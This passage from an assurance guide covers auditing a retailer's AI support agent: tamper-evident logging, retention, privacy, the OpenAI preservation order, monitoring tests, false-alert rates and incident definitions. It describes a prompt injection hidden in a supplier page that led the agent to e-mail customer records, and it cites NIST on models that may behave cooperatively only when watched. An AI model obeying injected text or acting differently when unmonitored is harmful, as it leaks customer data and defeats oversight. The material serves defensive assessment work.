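The owner of the log can also rebuild the whole chain, so that the edited sequence 554, 423, 354, 429 passes every check. Signatures stop an employee without the key from doing this, but not the key holder or a company that wants to mislead its assessors. Such a company could maintain two valid chains and show one to its insurer and the other to a regulator.

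Anchoring, which means regularly placing the latest hash where the log's owner can't change it, exposes truncation and rebuilding. If the retailer had e-mailed "four records, last hash 609" to its assessors at midnight, neither the shortened chain nor the rebuilt one would match the message. Two verifiers can also detect a double chain by comparing their anchored hashes.

An attacker can still rewrite entries newer than the last anchor. With nightly anchoring, an attacker who takes over the log store at 17:00 can rewrite everything since midnight. Hourly anchoring would limit this to an hour of entries. No schedule stops the attacker from adding false entries after the takeover, which the system will chain, sign and anchor like any others. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit. Their system protects the history from before the attack but can't guarantee that later entries are true.

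They also compare places to anchor. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor may do best with a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time, or with a transparency log, which is an append-only list that outsiders can check. Although they built a blockchain system themselves, they think a public blockchain is worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute have no intermediary they both trust. This suggests that the retailer doesn't need one; a nightly e-mail to the assessors' firm would be enough.

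The design also limits how much personal data an assessor has to see. It groups events into batches of, say, 100, hashes the events in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that one refund belongs to an anchored batch, the retailer hands over that record and seven hashes, so the assessor doesn't need to see the other 99 customers' records.

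An anchored hash is no substitute for a back-up. If the retailer loses the records themselves, the hash proves only that something once existed.

### What integrity costs

Aegis provides the best evidence against engineers' possible objection that all this will slow the agent down. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, even though its records are chained with SHA-256 and signed, which puts them at the top of the scale. Nian and colleagues report that 95 per cent of calls took no more than 14.7 milliseconds extra and 99 per cent no more than 23.1, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

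The measurement doesn't separate chaining and signing from extracting the call's arguments, a network round trip, classification and the policy check. Chaining and signing probably account for a small part of the total. The Flight Recorder, which doesn't screen calls this way, added a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For the retailer's 20,000 daily tool calls, that would add about one second of delay and ten megabytes of storage a day. Anchoring on a public blockchain, at the reported $2.30 per 100,000 events, would cost the retailer about $170 a year. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a prototype with mostly synthetic workloads, so these figures could be higher on a busy production system, though they would have to be much higher to be noticeable.

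The larger burden is staff time. Somebody has to look after the signing key and run the check, because tampering goes undetected unless someone recomputes the chain. The Flight Recorder caught every edit, deletion, reordering and double history in its tests, without false alarms. That result follows largely from the mathematics and mainly confirms that the program works. The retailer's assessors should test the retailer's own program in the same way, by changing one amount in a copy of the log and checking whether the program identifies the altered record. They should then remove the last ten entries from a fresh copy and run the program again. If it reports no problem, the chain has no working anchor.

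### How long to keep records

The right retention period depends mostly on how long incidents take to be noticed. Suppose the retailer reviews ten past incidents and finds that staff noticed them 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 14, 28, 45, 95 and 210 days after they began. Keeping logs for thirty days would have preserved records of the first day of seven incidents until staff noticed them. Ninety days would have covered eight, six months nine, and a year all ten.

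Logs also have to last through the investigation. If investigating the 95-day incident takes three weeks, the earliest entries have to be kept for 116 days, unless somebody stops the deletion on day 95. The ten delays are also likely to be too short to use as a guide, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed, and a company that deletes its logs after thirty days can rarely confirm an older incident. The Singapore government leaves the number of days blank, to be set for each system, so the scope document has to specify it.

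As AESIA quotes the EU's AI Act, Article 19 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the system's automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. A provider under the Act is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, which isn't always the company that supplies the model. The duty covers only logs under the company's control. Financial institutions keep theirs with the other documents that financial services law requires. AESIA's guide dates from December 2025, before this year's amendments to the Act, so a company that relies on these articles should have a lawyer check the current text.

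Keeping logs for six months would be too short for the retailer, whether or not the Act applies to it. The assessors need records from April onward, but under a six-month rule the retailer would have deleted everything from before 20 May by the time they finish testing on 20 November. The retailer should suspend deletion of the records they need when it signs the scope document.

However, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, and the chance that data might be useful one day is a weak reason to keep it. The CNIL, France's data-protection authority, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep security logs for between six months and a year. Keeping metadata for a year would fit that range and cover all ten incidents, but the retailer would find it harder to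 justify keeping everything its customers typed for that long.

Assessors need evidence that logs are deleted when the retention period ends, as they do for any other control. AESIA advises organisations to authorise and document every destruction of records. Assessors can search for a test conversation that should have expired in the log store, the back-ups and the SIEM, since a deletion program often reaches only one of them.

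### The text that investigators want

Customers type sensitive information into support chats, including card numbers and medical reasons for returning a product. OWASP's *Security Logging and Monitoring Failures* (2021) counts putting sensitive information into log files as a weakness in itself. For this reason, the AISVS draft's default is to keep prompts and replies out of the log, which can leave an investigator without the text from before the alert.

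How much the missing text matters depends on where the attack came from. In the kettle incident, the hidden instruction was on a supplier's page. If a customer had complained 45 days later, the analyst would have found the page from the metadata and seen the instruction in the stored version. If the attacker had typed the instruction into the chat instead, the only copy would have been in his message, and the analyst could not have recovered it from a log without the text.

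Metadata is often better than text for finding the right records, though. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches of structured fields with plain text searches in simulated investigations. When they looked for decisions by a guardrail (a filter on the agent's actions), every result from the structured search was relevant, compared with 1.3 per cent of the results from the text search. So the retailer can expect to find most problems through its metadata and will want the text mainly for the few conversations found that way.

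Hashes also protect less than they seem to. If a customer writes "Where is order 48213?", anyone with the log can hash that sentence with 100,000 order numbers and find the match in about a second. A hash that uses a secret key prevents this, provided the key isn't in the log store.

### Four ways to limit the exposure

The retailer could reduce the risk of keeping text in several ways, and each leaves the investigator with something different.

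| Measure | What an investigator can read | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before logging | Text without names, addresses or card numbers | The software misses some details and removes others that matter |
| Encrypted short-term storage | Everything, for a limited time | The incident comes to light too late |
| Access by two people | Everything the retailer has kept, once both agree | The second person is asleep, or approves without looking |
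| No retention at the provider | Whatever the retailer recorded itself | The provider can't fill gaps in the retailer's log |

The AISVS draft requires redaction even at its lowest level, with configurable rules for personal data, credentials and proprietary information. No software finds all such data. If each of the 20,000 daily tool calls contained one name and the software caught 98 per cent of the names, 400 a day would still reach the log.

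Redaction can also remove the evidence. If it replaces every e-mail address with asterisks, the analyst can't see that the kettle customer's record went to a stranger. One of Singapore's controls requires entries about account activity to include the user's identity and source address, but another lists personal information and network addresses among the details to mask. The controls suggest tokenisation as one solution. The software replaces each value with a token, always using the same token for the same value, and stores the key elsewhere. The analyst would then see that the recipient's token differed from the token for the address on file, without reading either address.

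Encrypted short-term storage keeps the evidence intact for a limited time. The Flight Recorder stores each event's full content separately from the fixed-size record in the chain, which holds only a hash of the content and some metadata. The retailer could therefore delete a conversation after thirty days without breaking the chain. Each event has its own encryption key, so the assessors could receive the keys to three conversations out of a thousand without being able to open the rest.

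That protection is limited because the system derives each event's key from a batch key, and each batch key from one master secret. A court that obtained a batch key could therefore read the whole batch, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge. Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, since anyone with the master secret can derive the key again. To erase it, the retailer has to delete the encrypted text and any back-ups. The Flight Recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

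Requiring two people to open the text discourages a curious employee from reading a neighbour's complaints, but it doesn't reduce the amount of text stored. It can also delay the analyst by an hour when she needs to know at three in the morning what the agent is responding to. The retailer could let her open a conversation alone in an emergency if the system immediately notifies her manager, who reviews the reason the next day. Assessors should test this emergency access at night.

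Provider settings can remove the provider's copy of the data, which the retailer doesn't control. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company normally removes text sent to and from its programming interface (API) from its logs after thirty days, and never logs it for customers who use Zero Data Retention. Under Zero Data Retention, the retailer's orchestration software holds the only full record of what the model received, so assessors should confirm that this record is complete before the retailer turns the setting on. They also need to check each connection, because the setting applies to particular endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests). They have to rely on the provider's contract and assurance report for evidence that it keeps its promise.

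The retailer could sensibly keep tokenised metadata and old supplier pages for a year, and encrypted conversations, with two-person access, for thirty days. The provider would retain nothing, if that option is available. An alert or complaint would trigger copying of the relevant conversations into the case file before they expired. With these limits, investigators would have had no text from the first day of three of the ten past incidents. The board may prefer to keep conversations for sixty days, which would reduce that to two, but it should know both numbers when it chooses.

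### The ChatGPT preservation order

A court can override a retention schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train models. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, US magistrate judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete and store them separately. The order included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

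Wang had refused a similar request in January. At that hearing she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted. OpenAI objected to keeping everything and cited privacy laws around the world. By May, she wrote, it still hadn't said whether it would set those chats aside without an order. A company with an answer ready might have received a narrower order.

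OpenAI called the demand an overreach. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and API customers, except those with Zero Data Retention, who had no data to preserve. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. District judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The parties then negotiated an agreement, approved in October, that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, a law firm's summary of the rulings. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and continue preserving data from certain listed accounts. A chat that an American user deleted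 in June 2025, expecting it to be gone within thirty days, could therefore still have been on OpenAI's servers that autumn. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access this data.

Other logs went to the publishers' side. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Before that handover, the two sides must agree on how to remove identifying details, according to the wording reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

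Anonymising the logs has led to a separate dispute. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* summarises court filings in which the publishers allege that billions of redactions hid newspapers' names and reporters' bylines and made the logs hard to search. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers asked the court in July to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence, and that the company did not immediately comment. These are one side's allegations, and redaction could cause this problem without any bad intent, since a rule that masks every person's name will also mask bylines.

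Maatman and colleagues conclude that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law, on its own, as an excuse for destroying possible evidence. They advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A retailer that can only switch deletion on or off for everyone would have to keep every customer's conversations to preserve one customer's. Zero retention avoids this problem for data the provider never stored, but a company that first adopts it after a dispute has begun may appear to be destroying evidence, so it should ask its lawyer beforehand.

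The assessors can test whether the retailer can pause deletion by using two invented customers whose conversations are about to expire. The retailer puts a legal hold on one conversation and lets the deletion program run. The held conversation should still be readable, and the other should be gone, including from the back-ups. The retailer then lifts the hold, and the remaining conversation should be deleted the next time the program runs. Somebody also needs to be responsible for the list of open holds, or the retailer may keep a customer's messages for years after the case has closed.

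## Testing whether monitoring detects misuse and attacks

The retailer could keep every log entry for a year, protect each one from tampering, and still learn of a theft only when a customer reports it. A person or an automated system has to examine the entries, so the scope document also needs conditions on monitoring. Assessors often hear "we monitor it", which can mean that an analyst responds within minutes or that the entries are stored but nobody reads them.

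### Four questions to ask separately

The assessor can break the claim into four questions and test each one.

| Question | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the activity visible? | Cause a known event and look for it in the data that the monitoring software reads. | The refund tool's back-up route writes no log entry. |
| Does a rule or model flag it? | Cause an event that the rule should catch and check whether the SIEM raises an alert. | The rule searches for a field that an upgrade has renamed. |
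| Does the alert reach someone? | Ask the person on duty to show the alert on her own screen. | Alerts go to the mailbox of someone who left in June. |
| Does that person act in time? | Cause an event without telling her when, and time her first effective step. | She closes the alert as false, or opens it four hours later. |

A failure early in the chain hides any later ones. If the back-up route writes no log entry, no rule can flag the refund, and the assessor can't tell whether the rule works. She can test the later stages separately, by feeding an invented log entry into the SIEM to test the rule and raising an alert by hand to test its delivery. She should then run at least one event through the whole chain, because a connection between stages can be broken even when each stage works. Even if each of the four stages works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain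 catches only about 66 per cent of events.

How quickly monitoring has to detect misuse or an attack depends on the harm. Nobody can recall a sent e-mail, so monitoring has to catch a leak before the next customer's record goes out. It has to catch refund fraud before the losses exceed what the board can accept. An attacker who gets one $100 refund every ten minutes takes $1,800 in three hours.

### What practitioners reported to NIST

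Monitoring covers much more than catching attackers. NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) divides it into six categories. The examples in the last column are for the retailer.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of questions about returns that the agent answers correctly |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Reply times and hours of downtime |
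| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers understand the replies |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | E-mails to addresses that are not on the customer's file |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and other rules? | Whether conversations disappear on schedule |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers wrongly lose refunds more often |

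The categories came from a literature review and three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal specialists (33 people), one for outside specialists (26) and one for NIST's AI Consortium (157). The report gives a total of over 250 participants, although these figures add up to 216. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the researchers followed citations and took suggestions from participants. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or test any method. The review covers papers only up to June 2025, so it leaves out more than a year of work on agents.

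Rao and colleagues list only one barrier specific to security monitoring, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour. Some AI systems seem to act differently when monitored, and a model might appear cooperative under observation but pursue other goals when it is unlikely to be caught. *New Report*, the NIST web page announcing the findings, describes the methods for detecting this as underexplored. Security monitoring also faces problems that several categories share, such as poor arrangements for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, which Rao and colleagues cover separately. The sensible response to possible deception is for the retailer to base its rules on records that the model can't influence, such as the refund service's ledger.

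The main logging problem, that records are scattered across many systems, also affects operational monitoring. One paper in the review adds that communication delays prevent anyone from recording every agent's state at the same instant. Delays also limit how quickly a rule can raise an alert. If the delivery company sends its e-mail log to the retailer every six hours, a rule that depends on that log can't raise an alert within ten minutes, however well the engineers write it.

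Workshop participants also said it was often unclear what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly, and one asked who could act on it. These complaints concern the fourth question, which better detection software cannot resolve.

### Attacks and declining quality

Some checklists mix security monitoring with quality and drift monitoring. Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in how that data relates to the right answer, which can make the system less accurate. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* mentions monitoring for misuse and for performance issues in the same phrase. The March 2026 draft of OWASP's AISVS covers both in one chapter, with ten requirements on abuse detection and alerting and eleven on drift and declining performance. Even at Level 1, the draft requires a company to continuously compare the model's accuracy with a baseline.

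A company could meet all eleven of those requirements without detecting a single attack. Quality measures are mostly averages, and attacks are rare. If five of the retailer's 20,000 daily tool calls are malicious, they can lower the share of correct calls by at most 0.025 percentage points, far less than it would vary from day to day. The agent may even score well during an attack because it can still answer the customer's question correctly, as it did in the kettle incident.

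Quality monitoring and security monitoring also need different people and deadlines. A support manager can wait until morning to correct an agent that quotes last year's return policy, but someone has to respond immediately, even at night, if the agent starts e-mailing customer records to a stranger. An assessor who finds "model monitoring" on a checklist should therefore ask which kind is meant, and accept a chart of weekly accuracy only as evidence of quality monitoring.

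They do overlap, though. A sudden rise in errors may be the first sign of an attack. At Level 3, the AISVS draft requires companies to distinguish sudden, unexplained shifts in behaviour from gradual, expected drift, and to have a way to escalate the sudden shifts to security staff. A model update that changes the agent's behaviour can also cause a security rule to miss events it used to catch. The retailer can use the same data for both purposes, as long as each purpose has its own rules and owners.

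Since that draft, RicoKomenda's *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12* (2026), a June change to the standard's text, has moved twelve logging requirements from other chapters into C12.

### A detection table for the retailer

A detection table lists each threat with the log that would reveal it, the rule that checks the log, the person who responds, the time allowed and the date of the last test. All the values here are invented.

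| Threat | Log source | Rule | Owner | Target time | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | E-mail tool, customer database | A customer's record goes to an address that is not on her file | Duty analyst | 10 minutes | 3 August 2026 |
| Unusual data access | Customer database | One conversation opens the records of more than two customers | Duty analyst | 30 minutes | 3 August 2026 |
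| Tool misuse | Refund service | One customer receives four refunds in a day | Duty analyst | 15 minutes | 12 May 2026 |
| Abnormal spending | Orchestration software, provider's usage figures | The cost of an hour's use is over three times the normal cost for that hour | Duty engineer | 1 hour | Never |
| Model extraction | Orchestration software | One account asks more than 300 questions in a day | Head of security | 1 day | Never |
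| Silent loss of logs | Heartbeat entries from each tool | Two heartbeats in a row fail to arrive | Duty analyst | 15 minutes | Never |

The rule for injected instructions checks where the e-mail went, not the text from the customer or the supplier's page. At Level 1, the AISVS draft requires software that recognises known patterns of prompt injection and known jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). Such software is cheap and worth having, but it is weak against new wording. A rule about the recipient works whatever the wording, but it can't detect an injected instruction to pay a refund, so every tool that could do harm needs its own rule.

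At Level 2, the draft adds requirements to detect unusual behaviour, such as odd conversation patterns, excessive retries and systematic probing, and to alert the security team in real time. Level 3 includes analysis of whole conversations to detect attacks in which no single message looks malicious. These requirements cover the first three of the assessor's questions reasonably well. But they set no time limits, so a company could meet the Level 2 requirement for alerts even if the security team didn't read them until after the weekend.

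Spending is a useful signal because many problems increase it, including an agent stuck in a loop, a thief with the retailer's access key, and a stranger using the shop's agent for homework. At Level 2, the draft requires the retailer to track tokens for each user and session, with alerts above a set threshold. Misuse that stays below the threshold won't trigger an alert, so it is sensible to check weekly totals as well.

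Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The retailer rents its model, so most of the loss would fall on the provider, and only the provider could spot an attempt spread across many of its customers. The retailer can reasonably give this row a low priority if it records that decision in the table.

The assessor should check the last column first. Three of the six rules have never been tested, including the one that would have caught June's nine days without refund logging. For the other three, the test date has to be later than the most recent change to the rule, the tool or the log format. Under the UK Government's *Principle* on security monitoring, part of its policy handbook for departments, monitoring should similarly change with the organisation's technology and the threats it faces.

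The same handbook advises designers to keep communication between components simple, because unplanned communication is then easier to detect. The retailer's orchestration software, for example, should contact only the model provider, the document store, the tools and the log store. A connection to anywhere else would justify a seventh row, and a simple rule that flags such connections should produce few false alerts.

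### Seeded test events

A seeded test event is a harmless event that the assessors cause to see whether the monitoring responds. As with the $101 refund, both sides agree on the kind of event in advance, but the analysts don't know the time or amount. Engineers may exempt the invented customers from the alert rules to keep test data out of their statistics, so the assessors should check for this.

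Suppose the assessor sends an invented customer's record to an outside address she controls. She should write down every step, including the ones that go well.

| What to record | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Exact time and content of the test | 10:00:00, one record to an address not on file |
| Arrival in the log store | 10:00:04, all fields correct |
| Rule match | 10:03 |
| Delivery of the alert | 10:03, to the duty analyst's queue, with a link to the trace |
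| First look by a person | 10:26 |
| Her judgement | A real leak |
| First effective step | 10:31, e-mail tool switched off |

The retailer passes scope line "Monitoring 2", which required an alert with a link to the trace within ten minutes, but the alert then went unopened for twenty-three minutes. If the assessor recorded only "pass", the board would not learn of this delay. Engineers can also use the timings to see which delay to reduce, since a faster rule could save at most three minutes.

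She also needs harmless events that resemble attacks but should not produce an alert, such as three refunds in a day, or a record sent to an address a customer registered that morning. Without them, a rule that flagged every e-mail would get a perfect score.

The test events should be spread over nights and weekends, when fewer people are on duty. A few events can reveal a broken rule but can't measure the detection rate precisely, since detecting eight out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Analysts may also be unusually attentive during the three-week assessment. Running one event each month afterwards, at a random time, would better show ordinary performance.

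### How many alerts are real

Seeded events show how many attacks the monitoring catches. If harmless activity sets off alerts too often, no one will have time to read them.

Suppose 5 of the retailer's 20,000 daily tool calls are malicious. A detector checks every call, catches 80 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones, the rate Aegis had in its test on 500 harmless calls.

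| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious calls | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless calls | 240 | 19,755 | 19,995 |
| All calls | 244 | 19,756 | 20,000 |

Only 4 of the 244 alerts (1.6 per cent) are real. At ten minutes each, the 240 false alerts take 40 hours a day, a full day's work for five people. The true load could easily be half or double this, because the rate is based on only six errors in 500 calls.

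The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of calls that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless calls that it flags, then:

> share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For the retailer, *p* is 0.00025, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.012. Raising *d* to 1, so that the detector catches every attack, increases the share of real alerts only from 1.6 to 2.0 per cent. Halving *f* instead doubles the share to 3.2 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 0.02 per cent, or one harmless call in 5,000, which is a sixtieth of the assumed rate. A vendor who advertises only a detection rate has therefore left out the false-positive rate, which matters more.

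Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about conventional computer networks. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rarely the event it detects occurs. His opening example is a medical test with 99 per cent accuracy for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

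Axelsson then imagined a small site that produces a million audit records and suffers two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, but with a more realistic detection rate of 70 per cent, 58 per cent of the alarms would be real. If the site produced 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2 per cent of its alarms could be real. Axelsson believed that such a low share would quickly teach staff to ignore all alarms, even if they had time to investigate each one.

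His frequencies were assumptions, as he acknowledged, and so is the figure of five malicious calls for the retailer. If the true number were one a day, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the alerts would be real. The claim about staff is also a judgement rather than an experimental result, and he called for research on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. The retailer can collect its own evidence by seeding events, which show whether its analysts still open and correctly judge a real-looking alert after months of false ones.

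### Reducing the false alerts

The easiest remedy is to find out what causes the false alerts. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false positives should be analyzed as deeply as true ones. If 90 of the retailer's 240 false alerts come from customers who ask about several orders in one message, a single change to the rule removes over a third of them. An O'Reilly post on false alerts recommends finely tuned detections and higher-fidelity logs, which for the retailer would include the address on file.

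Risk tiers reserve immediate alerts for the calls that can do the most harm. The agent pays about 150 refunds and sends about 150 e-mails a day. If an analyst gets immediate alerts only for these 300 calls, and the detector performs as before, she will see three or four false alerts a day. If all five malicious calls are refunds or e-mails, she will also see four real ones. More than half of her alerts will then be real, and reviewing all of them will take about an hour and a quarter a day. Alerts about the other 19,700 calls can wait for a daily review. However, if someone only makes the agent look up records and reads them in the chat, the analyst may not notice until the next day.

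Linking alerts can mean grouping those that share a task number or customer, so that the analyst opens one case instead of six. It can also mean waiting for a second signal before calling her. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, requiring both to flag a call reduces false alarms from 240 a day to about three, but catches only 64 per cent of malicious calls. In practice, the mistakes are rarely independent, since an unusual but honest customer may well set off both detectors. Because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that set how long to wait before responding. Waiting is reasonable for a suspicious pattern of questions, but a poor choice for an e-mail that contains a customer's record.

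With automated triage, software checks each alert first and closes those it classifies as false. If it correctly closes 90 per cent of the false alerts and wrongly closes 10 per cent of the real ones, the analyst's load drops from 244 alerts to about 28, or less than five hours' work. But the software also wrongly closes a real alert every two or three days, on top of the attacks the detector misses. Rereading a random sample of closed alerts would rarely reveal these errors, because fewer than one in 500 closed alerts is real. Seeded events are a better test, provided they also go through the triage software.

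Many companies would use a language model to triage alerts, and text that manipulated the agent could then manipulate the triage model too. The retailer can reduce this risk by giving the triage model structured fields, such as the recipient and the address on file, and leaving out the conversation text where possible. It should also never let the triage model close alerts in the highest tier. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how human review and model-based judging should work together, and Rao and colleagues list the balance between them as an open question.

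### Target: alerts without action

At the US retailer Target in 2013, monitoring software detected the attack but staff didn't respond. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a majority staff report, dates the attackers' entry into the network to 12 November. They got in with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and by 30 November they had infected most of Target's payment terminals. That day they also installed software to send out the stolen data.

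Target's antivirus software flagged a server around 28 November. Its intrusion detection software flagged the same server, raising an urgent alert each time the thieves installed malware, on 30 November and around 2 December, when they began transferring data out. According to the report, the security team didn't react, and it hadn't allowed the detection software to delete malware automatically. Company officials testified that they learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December. The thieves took data on 40 million payment cards and personal details of up to 70 million people.

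Target would apparently have had good answers to the first three questions and a very bad one to the fourth. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff suggest that the team may have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. If only 1.6 per cent of alerts are real, an analyst who dismisses one is right more than 98 per cent of the time. The report doesn't give the number of alerts Target's team received that week, and without it nobody can judge fairly whether the team was negligent. Its account of the alerts also comes from press coverage, because Target hadn't finished its own investigation.

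An assessor certified Target as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. An unannounced test event that autumn could have shown whether anyone responded to an urgent alert. This is a reason for the retailer to put the likely harm in an alert's title, since "Customer record sent to unknown address" is harder to dismiss than the name of a rule.

### Equifax: monitoring that had stopped

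According to the House Oversight Committee (2018), attackers spent 76 days in the credit bureau Equifax's network while the device that should have inspected the traffic was inactive. They entered on 13 May 2017, found a file of unencrypted passwords and used them to reach 48 more databases. They sent those databases 9,000 queries and located personal data 265 times. The device had been inactive for nineteen months because its security certificate had expired. Equifax renewed the certificate on 29 July and immediately noticed suspicious traffic.

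GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), from the audit office of the US Congress, gives a shorter lapse of about ten months before the breach. By both accounts, the device was inactive for the whole attack. The committee's announcement, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), adds that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. The fault was therefore in how the company tracked certificates, so fixing the one device would have left most of the problem in place.

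A monitoring device that has stopped working and a quiet network look the same to people waiting for alerts. An assessor reviewing Equifax's network plan would have found the device in the right place, and the alert rules may have been excellent. Sending one harmless test file past the device would have revealed the fault, as would an automatic monthly test that raised an alarm if the expected alert didn't appear.

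The retailer's monitoring depends on similar things that expire, such as the SIEM's credential for reading the refund log and the certificate on its connection to the log store. The assessors should ask for a list of these with their expiry dates and owners. They can then let one expire on a test copy and check whether the duty analyst hears about it within fifteen minutes, the target for silent loss of logs.

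## Testing whether the organisation can respond to an incident

Even if the right alert reaches the duty analyst within minutes, the retailer can still spend an afternoon arguing about whether it is a security matter and who may switch off the agent. The scope document has one line on containment and one on reconstruction, but neither covers an unread inbox, a forgotten deadline or a task queue that restarts by itself.

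### What counts as an AI security incident

SP 800-61 Revision 3 (Nelson et al.), NIST's guidance on incident response, uses the US federal legal definition of an incident, which doesn't mention AI. An incident is an event that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. A violation of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules also counts, as does an imminent threat of one.

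There is no widely accepted definition of an AI incident. OWASP acknowledged this in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (July 2025), and the law firm Mayer Brown was still quoting the passage in slides from February 2026. The slides sort incidents by whether someone attacks the AI, someone misuses the AI or its data, or the AI breaks. Kumakaw, in *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's trust and safety team, counts problems with a model's output and logic, including hallucinations (confident false statements), as AI incidents. The OWASP guide is for security practitioners without deep knowledge of generative AI, and its examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer to a data leak through ChatGPT's Operator agent.

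Broad definitions suit a company that wants one list of everything that goes wrong with its AI, but they are less useful to a duty analyst, because the agent may misquote the return policy several times a day and each error would count as an incident. The scope document can define an AI security incident as an incident in NIST's sense in which the AI deployment was the target, the means or the source of the harm.

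| Case | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent quotes last year's return policy. | Model error | The answer is wrong, but no data or system is at risk. |
| The agent refunds the wrong $40 order. | Model error, at first | It becomes an incident if someone is inducing the mistakes or the refunds break a security rule. |
| The agent shows a customer someone else's address. | AI security incident | Confidentiality is lost, even without an attacker. |
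| A filter blocks an attack typed into the chat. | Event to log | The attempt failed and left nothing behind. |
| An engineer finds a hidden instruction in a stored page that no conversation has retrieved. | AI security incident | The next question about that product could trigger it. |
| A thief uses the agent's credential to pay himself refunds, bypassing the model. | AI security incident | Responders have to revoke the credential and check everything the agent did with it. |
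| Someone steals a laptop that holds a customer list. | Ordinary breach | The AI deployment played no part. |
| A support worker pastes a complaint into a personal chatbot account. | Ordinary breach | An AI service received the data, but the retailer's agent did nothing. |
| The model provider's service fails for two hours. | Operational fault | It is a security incident only if an attack or a broken security rule caused it. |

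Public databases sometimes classify incidents differently. The AI Incident Database lists a 2025 case at a New South Wales agency that involved ChatGPT and data on applicants to a housing programme. The agency notified the privacy commissioner and restricted unauthorised AI tools, much as it might have responded to a leak through any other website. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) describes a worldwide outage that involved no harm under the OECD monitor's framework.

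Assessors can test the retailer's written criteria by having two analysts apply them separately to the same ten invented cases. The analysts may disagree about a label or two, but it is more serious if only one of them would have stopped the e-mails, because analysts should never delay containment until they have chosen a label.

### What to verify at each stage

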